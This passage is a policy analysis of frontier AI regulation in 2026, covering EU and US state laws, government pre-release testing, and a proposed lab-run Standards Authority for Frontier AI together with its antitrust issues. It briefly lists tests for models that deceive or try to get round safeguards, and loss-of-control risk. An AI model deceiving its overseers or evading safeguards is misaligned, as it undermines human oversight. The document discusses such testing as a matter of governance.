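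Under the code, as quoted by METR (2025), each company will adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR takes to mean meeting and exceeding best practice. The code does not name a test, a number of attempts or a score. In principle, when one lab improves its testing, the others have to match it. If Anthropic published a better way to test for biological risk, the AI Office could ask OpenAI why it had not done something as good. Whether this happens depends on the office having enough experts to argue with the labs about methods.

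Developers can refuse to sign the code, but they must then show another way that they meet the AI Act. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed and still finished last in the AI Safety Index. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the index in June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone, so a later edition will be a better test of the law.

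California's SB 53 requires less. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, including how far outsiders took part. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while the government checks their claims. The approach is partly meant to gather evidence for later laws. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be, which will largely determine whether outsiders can compare them.

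New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with Senate Bill 315, and Anthropic supported all three state laws. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's changes removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. Under the ban, someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, and courts might gradually have turned those decisions into a common threshold.

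The penalties also differ. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. A large lab could treat California's fine as a minor expense, but not the EU's.

### Governments as testers

A government institute that tests every lab's models can produce comparable results without any agreement between the labs. The US institute that became CAISI signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Late that year, it and its British counterpart jointly tested new models from both companies before release and published reports on the models' biological, cyber and software abilities. The same teams tested the two companies' models within weeks of each other, but neither report set a level at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

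These arrangements depend on the labs' consent. The UK institute reportedly did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institutes also keep some of their methods and results secret, with good reason when they involve weapons. A common government test therefore does not automatically become one the labs use themselves.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, on access to models before release, gave the federal government a larger role. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the order an incremental move and proposes going much further. Under his plan, models above a certain amount of computing power would have to pass third-party tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block those that failed. An order to agencies can't impose such duties on companies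 unless an existing law supports them.

That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, the Future of Life Institute reports. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. These measures were far more forceful than anything in a lab's own policy. But unless the government explains which ability or test result led to such an order, other labs can't tell how to avoid the next one, and they may conclude that these orders depend more on politics than on test results.

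### How much comes from the law

Legal requirements have had their clearest effect on which risks labs assess. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that the company's separate legal framework assesses both, along with weapons and loss of control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also leaves out manipulation, but the company's May 2026 document explaining its legal compliance includes it. OpenAI had dropped its mandatory disinformation tests a year earlier, so the law brought back a related category.

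Google DeepMind is a less certain case. It added manipulation to its main framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published the code. It may have done so because of the code or because its researchers were already studying the problem.

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks, Anthropic was the first to try it, and legislators then made it compulsory. GovAI considers such frameworks a foundation of the Californian, New York and European rules. The laws also spread the practice to companies that might not otherwise have adopted it. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta and xAI, as well as the three leading companies, published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI uses one definition of "systemic" risk to cover both California's law and Europe's, which suggests that a global company will often write one set of rules for several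 governments.

The law has had much less effect on test methods, thresholds and consequences. The labs are moving towards a common form of argument, the safety case, in which a developer makes a structured argument that a system is safe and supports it with evidence, as is also done in aviation and nuclear power. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for models at its critical levels, Anthropic recommends strong arguments of this kind to the whole industry, and OpenAI is working on rules for them. No law made the labs choose this form. Each lab can still decide which tests to include in its case, so the shared form makes their documents more alike but not their measurements.

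The most intrusive outside checks are also voluntary. No American law required Anthropic to give METR's staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, or OpenAI to invite four groups onto its premises. The labs can withdraw that access, as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Legally required checks are less intrusive, but a lab cannot cancel them when a competitor gets ahead.

SB 53 may also discourage ambitious promises, because it requires labs to follow the frameworks they publish. A lab that promises 100 hours of expert testing and does 80 has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and does 20 probably has not. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal documents separate from their more ambitious policies. Anthropic says this keeps its policy focused on the most serious risks, which is plausible, but the separation also limits what a regulator can enforce.

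A law could avoid this problem by setting the minimum itself, as Amodei's plan would. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside the steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. Amodei wrote that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A lab that asks for a legal minimum while loosening its own promises is not necessarily hypocritical, since a rule that also binds its rivals puts it at less of a disadvantage than a promise that binds only itself. The lab could show that it is sincere by running the proposed tests now and publishing the results in a form its rivals could copy.

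## The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In mid-2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each asked for some form of government-backed testing of frontier models. By September their companies were reportedly planning their own standards body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The plan has brought the three labs closer to common safety standards than any other, but it is weaker than what any of their leaders had proposed.

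### Three proposals

In June, Amodei called for a federal power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. He left open whether the testing would be done by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The power would cover only the four risks he named, with protections against political favouritism. He said Anthropic had not asked for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a law might have required pointless tests and missed the real dangers. He thought the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had ended that uncertainty.

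OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wanted Congress to combine the California, New York and Illinois laws into one federal law that would override state laws, and to strengthen CAISI, the government's testing office. In the Financial Times, Altman also proposed an international forum. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes it as a US-led body that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to enforce compliance. Such a body could put pressure on foreign developers, which a domestic agency can do only by controlling its own market. The pressure would be weaker on countries that are content with Chinese open-weight models.

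On July 14, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body like FINRA, funded by industry and under federal oversight. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent" and wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the tests to develop standards.

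Amodei and Hassabis would both accept private testers under government supervision. They disagree more about who can stop a release and when. Amodei wants the power to block a model to be in place from the first day, while Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews.

### Hassabis's design

The plan has six steps:

1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. A model that meets it is "Frontier-class", and its developer is a "Frontier Lab".
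2. The body encourages Frontier Labs to publish model cards, keep their systems secure, vet key staff and pay for safety research.
3. Labs voluntarily share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release.
4. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is at stake.
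5. The body updates the tests, perhaps every quarter at first, and replaces those that have become too easy. It consults the labs on the early tests, but later writes its own and keeps them secret.
6. Once the procedure has proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass before its developer can deploy it in the United States.

The first step determines who has to take part. Amodei would base this on the computing power used to train a model, which a developer knows before training starts. Hassabis would use benchmarks that measure what a model can do, which would also identify a dangerous model trained with little computing power. But nobody can run the benchmarks until the model exists, and scores depend on how hard testers try to draw out the model's abilities. A developer that wanted to avoid the tests could therefore make little effort and submit the resulting low score.

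Hassabis would also update the threshold "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities", which could mean two things. If the threshold rises with the best models, a developer that stays six months behind might never reach it, even after its models gain the abilities that made last year's frontier models worth testing. If the threshold stays at the level where a model becomes dangerous, the number of developers above it will grow every year. The second reading fits Hassabis's worries better. He said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's dangerous cyber abilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones.

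The 30 days in the third step are a maximum, although Kahn's account of the proposal suggested they were a minimum. A lab could hand over a model a week before launch and still follow the plan. Thirty days would be enough for automated tests, but tight for a human uplift trial. The body would also need a large staff. If three labs each released four major models a year and each review took 30 days, the reviews would add up to 360 days, so the body would be reviewing a model almost all the time. Two labs often release models within days of each other, and the body would then need either two teams or a queue, which would favour whichever lab submitted first.

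Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power. He told Axios that he wanted to limit the labs' influence with a board made up mostly of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would fill the other seats.

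The last step is the least developed. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the procedure was robust enough to become mandatory, or by when. A lab that expected to fail could always argue that the tests weren't ready, and it would have some evidence, since careful teams have got different scores from the same test. Congress could instead make the tests mandatory on a fixed date unless an independent panel found that they did not work. The labs would then have a reason to improve the tests rather than criticise them.

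Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough. This power would go far beyond testing and would be the most legally difficult part of the plan.

### How the government dropped out

The labs first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one, but the order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both articles relay the same story in The Information, and both explanations can be true, because the two executives may have swayed officials.

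李 reports that the White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. The labs had asked for oversight, which makes it harder to describe SAFA simply as an attempt to escape regulation, though they may still be happy to write the rules first.

On September 12, Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment. OpenAI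 said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The federal government offered little help that week. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" the day before Lehane spoke, and the House was about to recess until after the November elections. Lehane said OpenAI would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risk, "whatever we can get through".

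On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The story cited unnamed people familiar with the plan. The latest detailed reports are also from September. As of early December, there is no public sign that SAFA has opened, appointed a chief executive or published a standard, though the target date has not passed. OpenAI's confirmation of joint work is still the strongest public evidence for the plan.

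### What SAFA would do

SAFA would start from what the labs have already promised. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese report on the plan, says that it would turn their voluntary commitments into specific standards of practice. Here is how the rest of the plan compares with Hassabis's proposal:

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA as reported, September 2026 |
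|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Oversight of the body and help with tests | None planned |
| Developers covered | Anyone whose model meets the benchmark threshold | SAFA would set benchmarks; Meta and many open-source developers probably not in the first round |
| Tests before release | The body reviews each frontier model | Support for third-party tests; the working group has not decided whether SAFA runs its own |
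| Secret tests | Yes, in time | Not reported |
| Incidents | Labs work with the body on serious flaws found after release | Common reporting rules |
| Outside auditors | The body encourages more of them | SAFA sets the qualifications they need |
| Failing a test | No penalty at first, later no release in the US | Not reported |

Turning promises into standards would be useful where the promises are vague. Google DeepMind commits to involving outsiders "where required or appropriate", and a standard could define when that is. But the labs' promises differ, and SAFA would have to decide whose to adopt. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks in their main policies and Anthropic does not, so SAFA will leave cyberattacks out if it includes only what all three already promise.

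The labs will probably find incident reporting the easiest part to agree on, because the break-ins of summer 2026 showed them which details they need to settle.

Rules for auditors could matter outside SAFA. Under the EU's code of practice, a lab can sometimes go without independent evaluators if it has looked for qualified ones and found none. A lab would find it much harder to claim there were none if its own standards body published a list of them. The companies that signed the White House accord in September also promised to use an independent auditor, and somebody has to decide who counts as independent. But the labs could keep out an auditor they found too critical.

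Even qualified auditors can get different scores from the same model, as the government institutes did in their pilot. A single SAFA team that tested every model with the same settings would avoid much of this variation. CAISI already does some of that work, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more, 李 reports. They have not settled how to divide the work. OpenAI seems to want both bodies, since its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* repeats the company's call for a stronger CAISI. In the same post, OpenAI also supports Appia, a project that will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI models, infrastructure and applications. Labs could end up with several sets of common standards, and each lab could choose the set that suited it.

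Enforcement is the largest gap. FINRA is backed by law and the nuclear industry's INPO is backed by a regulator, but a lab that left SAFA would lose only some reputation. The members could give SAFA some power by contract. For example, each could pay a deposit that it would lose if it skipped an agreed test. In the game-theory example, a lab gained $0.5 billion by skipping a test that the others ran. If SAFA had a one-in-four chance of catching that lab, the deposit would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it without any other penalty. Companies of this size could afford that, but there is no report that they have discussed it.

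The labs seem to want support from both parties, judging by the people under consideration for the top posts. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a White House adviser on AI under Trump until June 2026. Other candidates include Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg. The candidates for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Nobody had formally approached some of these people by late September, and some may no longer be under consideration.

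Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as anyone, but each would have a conflict of interest. METR would presumably want SAFA to recognise it as a qualified auditor, and Christiano's foundation is tied to one of the labs that SAFA would assess. Almost everyone who understands frontier testing has worked for a lab, an evaluator or a government institute, so SAFA will need strict rules on when advisers must stand aside.

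### The cartel charge and other objections

On September 13, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but The Straits Times reports that he disputes who should help write them and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

Hassabis's proposal addresses part of this. Start-ups and universities whose models fall below the threshold would be exempt, open-source developers would be represented on the board, and any company could become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model. He thinks labs would want the title for its prestige.

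If Meta and the open-source developers stay out of SAFA's first round, they will avoid the cost of the tests but have no say in the first rules, which the three founders will write. By the time a fourth company reaches the threshold, those rules may suit the founders' models, software and staff. SAFA also sets the threshold, so the founders could influence when a rival has to start paying for tests.

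The cost would then be much harder for a small company to bear. Suppose the tests and audits cost $20 million a year. A lab with $100 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while a start-up with $200 million would spend 10%, just as it was catching up with the leaders. SAFA could solve most of this by charging fees in proportion to revenue. Open-weight developers have another problem that SAFA can't easily solve, because they cannot withdraw or repair the copies that people have already downloaded. This makes it more important that their models pass a test before release, and it makes a mistake in the test more serious.

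Gomez has an interest in this dispute, because Cohere competes with the three labs. METR also found that Cohere's safety policy set no capability thresholds. Neither fact makes the complaint wrong. The founders could answer it without weakening any test, by publishing drafts, letting outsiders comment and giving smaller developers seats on the committees that write the tests.

Other critics object to self-regulation itself. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam, Stan reports. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' existing industry body, doubted that another organisation would solve much, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry, 李 reports. The Forum has not given its members a common test,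 which supports that doubt.

Clark's comment suggests the labs would reply that common tests have to exist before a law can require them, and that companies can develop them faster than Congress can act. But a voluntary standard can also make a law seem unnecessary, as Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts. The founders could show that they meant SAFA as a first step by including a clause in its charter that requires it to hand over its tests to a public regulator once one exists. No such clause has been reported, though few details of the plan are public.

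### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An article in the legal publication Lawfare proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publish guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

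An agreement on test methods is fairly safe under the rule of reason. If three labs adopt the same test for biological risk, each still decides what to charge, what to build and when to release it, and customers get results they can compare. The labs would mainly need to keep prices, launch dates and product plans out of the discussion.

An agreement to delay releases is riskier because it keeps better products from customers. Suppose one lab's new model would force the other two to cut their prices by 10%, on combined sales of $5 billion a month. If all three agreed to wait two months, the other two would keep $1 billion that their customers would otherwise have saved, whether or not the delay made anybody safer. A court would have trouble telling whether the labs had agreed to wait for safety or for profit.

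A good motive might not help either. In 1978 an American engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason does not let companies claim that competition itself is harmful. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim.

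A shared threshold falls between the two. If each lab holds back its own model until its safeguards pass, the delay depends on that lab's results, not on a date the rivals chose together. The risk rises if rivals sit on the committee that decides whether a model has passed. Auditor qualifications also carry a risk, because if SAFA rejected an evaluator and all three labs then refused to hire it, the evaluator could accuse them of a boycott.

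Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. That is reasonable if the labs discuss only tests and reporting. However, under American law, customers and competitors can also sue for three times their losses, so the labs' legal risk doesn't depend only on what the current government thinks. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere risk of scrutiny may deter labs from clearly beneficial cooperation. Companies can ask the FTC or the Justice Department for an opinion in advance, but the law and policy journal Just Security notes that this often takes months. A lab may have released another model by the time it gets an answer.

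To remove the doubt, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a bill in July, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal describes it as a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from American models. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they coordinated any action, and they would bear the burden of proof.

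The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, a related proposal offered by Representative Bob Latta, went further on delay. It had a separate clause for companies that coordinate strategies to reduce AI security risks "via delaying". Its drafters evidently thought that permission to share information would not cover a joint delay.

Google supports the Schiff and Banks bill, even though OpenAI sees no need for a waiver. The two companies' lawyers may differ in how much risk they accept, or Google may want protection for Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but the exemption does not appear to have become law.

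Federal oversight would have helped here too. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the New York Stock Exchange to fix its members' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because the SEC supervised the commissions. A SAFA under a federal agency might have had similar protection, depending on what Congress wrote into the law. The labs lost this possible defence, along with a source of authority, when they gave up on oversight.

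The European Union's rules are similar but say more about standards. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a technical standard is normally acceptable if four things are true:

- participation in writing it is unrestricted;
- the procedure is transparent;
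- nobody is obliged to comply with it;
- everyone can use it on fair terms.

SAFA might fail the first condition if only three companies write its rules, and it would fail the third if its members had to follow them. Failing either condition would not make it illegal, and the labs could still defend it by showing that it brought real benefits, that consumers shared in them, that the restrictions were necessary and that enough competition remained. They would need this defence if the standard were binding, but probably not if it were voluntary and membership were open. Letting other developers help draft the rules would therefore help SAFA both in court and against the charge that it is a cartel.

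### Which pressures the participants credit

Hassabis cited danger and government action as reasons. He told Axios that today's AI-driven cyber risks were "warning shots", and that the Trump administration's crackdown on Anthropic's models in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call". Amodei also pointed to the cyber abilities of Anthropic's own model. Lehane gave a more general reason, that it was "better to try to work together to prioritize safety", and used airlines as an example of an industry whose companies help one another with safety.

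The June crackdown also gave the labs a commercial reason to want a standard, on top of any sincere concern about safety. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its most powerful models, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, hoping to avoid the same treatment. A 30-day review would take longer than Anthropic's negotiations did, but a lab could plan for it and finish it before announcing a launch date.

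Employees and the press get less credit. Neither Hassabis's essay nor Lehane's reported remarks mentioned them. The timing also limits how much they could have contributed to the original idea. Hassabis published his plan on July 14, after promoting it privately for months. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in two days after he published, AI workers published their petition two weeks after, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic almost two months after.

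These events could still have turned a proposal into negotiations. If the labs had been talking for "several weeks" by September 15, they probably started in or shortly before August, after the break-in and the petition but before the resignations. 李 writes that the security incidents made the matter more urgent. Public concern may also have affected what the companies said, since OpenAI confirmed the talks within days of Coxon's warning.

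The labs' earlier technical cooperation may have helped, although nobody involved publicly credits it. OpenAI came away from the tests that it and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 wanting more standardisation, and the Frontier Model Forum had already brought the three companies' safety staff together. Executives explaining a new institution to the public are more likely to mention a threat than a working relationship between engineers.
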